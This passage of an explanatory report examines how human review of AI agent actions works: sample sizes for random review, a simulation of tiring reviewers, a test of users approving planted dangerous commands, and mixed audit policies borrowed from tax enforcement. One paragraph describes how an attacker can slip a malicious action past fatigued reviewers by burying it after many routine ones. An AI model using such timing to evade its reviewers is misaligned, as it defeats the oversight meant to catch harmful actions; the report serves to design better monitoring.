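Random review catches little misbehavior when misbehavior is rare, but it can show how much the other policies miss. If misbehavior occurs at rate *q* and reviewers catch it with probability *c*, the chance that *n* random reviews find at least one case is

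1 − (1 − *qc*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 / (*qc*).

| Rate of misbehavior | Reviews needed if reviewers catch everything | If they catch 90% | If they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 330 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 100,000 |

By the same calculation, many harmful outputs can remain even when a review finds none. If 500 random reviews find nothing and reviewers catch every harmful output, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of outputs are harmful, or 60 in 10,000. If reviewers catch only 30% of harmful outputs, that limit rises to 2%, or 200 in 10,000.

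Estimating a rate takes more reviews than finding one example. To measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about half its true value, a team needs roughly 15,000 reviews, even if reviewers catch every case. In a similar example from Attenberg and colleagues, one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier misses 5% of those pages, so people would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

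A team can get more from a small sample by drawing it only from the cases its other policies skip. Suppose it reviews 500 of the 9,000 sure cases at random and finds one harmful output. Each reviewed case represents 18, and reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs, so the best estimate is 18 / 0.9 = 20 harmful outputs among the 9,000. But with only one example, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 110. The team would need to repeat the sampling many times or accept a rough estimate of how much it is missing.

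The estimate also depends on the catch rate, which a team can measure only by planting known misbehavior. If reviewers can't recognize some kind of misbehavior, they will miss it however large the sample, as random tax audits missed foreign accounts. Random review also has a deterrent advantage, which the inspection game illustrates, because offenders who can't predict which cases reviewers will read can't count on any particular case going unread.

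### When more review catches less

The calculations so far assume that reviewers do as well on the last case as on the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who tire. An automatic guard scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%.

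| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls to 20% reliability by the 65th case. If the guard sends all 125 actions, the reviewer is nearly useless for the last 60. If the guard sends fewer, it approves some dangerous actions by itself, but the reviewer catches more of the rest.

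Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the exact shape of the decline is a guess. One person labeled the actions, and 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The simulation therefore shows that too much review can backfire, but a company can't use it to decide how much review to do.

Turan's results suggest how an attacker could exploit tired reviewers. Turan hid one malicious action after a series of routine ones, and the reviewer had a capacity of 25. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. Under a policy that sent only 26%, it did not succeed at all until there were about 100 routine actions.

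Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company paid 1,053 people to use its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked that command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

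Fatigue may explain the decline, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than a developer would on a real project. The dangerous commands were rare, and earlier experiments on visual search suggest that rarity alone would lead people to miss more of them.

An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught 6 of those. Adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the two seem to have shared some weaknesses. Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in showing that the classifier works, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

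People may pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A recent failure can also make reviewers more alert, perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a task with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the results suggest that planting obvious problems might keep reviewers alert only if it is done often.

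### Combining the policies

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that AI systems should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. This limits how much people have to read, but it leaves out cases that look both safe and unimportant, so the team wouldn't learn how much harm those cases contain.

Tax data show that a mixed policy can supply this information with little sacrifice. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used past random audits to simulate different ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000. They measured how much unpaid tax each method found and how accurately it estimated the average for all returns.

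| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted unpaid tax | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, plus a 10% random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, but favoring higher risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The last method gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection, then corrected for this by weighting each selected return in the estimate. A return with a one-in-ten chance of selection, for example, counted as ten returns. This method found 95% as much unpaid tax as always choosing the returns with the highest predictions, and it almost eliminated the bias. But a single estimate could be far off, because a few returns that were unlikely to be selected could have a large effect on it. The simulation also assumed that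 the random audits were correct, so it couldn't account for evasion they missed.

The best mixture depends on facts that a team reviewing AI outputs may not know. The table uses patterns A and B again, with the same 500 reviews and catch rates. The last column changes pattern B so that each harmful output in a sure case does ten times as much damage as one in an unsure case.

| How the team divides 500 reviews | Harm prevented, pattern A | Harm prevented, pattern B | Pattern B with tenfold harm in sure cases |
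|---|---|---|---|
| All on unsure cases | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All on sure cases, chosen at random | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| At random across all cases | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| 400 on unsure cases, 100 on sure ones | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

If all harm is equal, a team that doesn't know which pattern it faces should favor the unsure cases. Choosing them would lose 0.2 in pattern B, while choosing the sure cases would lose 2.2 in pattern A. In the last column, the team should favor the sure cases instead, so it needs some estimate of the stakes before it uses doubt to decide what to review.

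The team catches fewer harmful outputs in pattern A when it makes 100 of its reviews random, as in the bottom row. In those random reviews, it would find on average 0.04 harmful outputs per round in pattern A and 0.16 in pattern B, so it could rarely tell the two patterns apart after a single round. After 20 rounds, the expected totals would be 0.8 and 3.2, enough to give the team some idea of whether it was looking in the right place.
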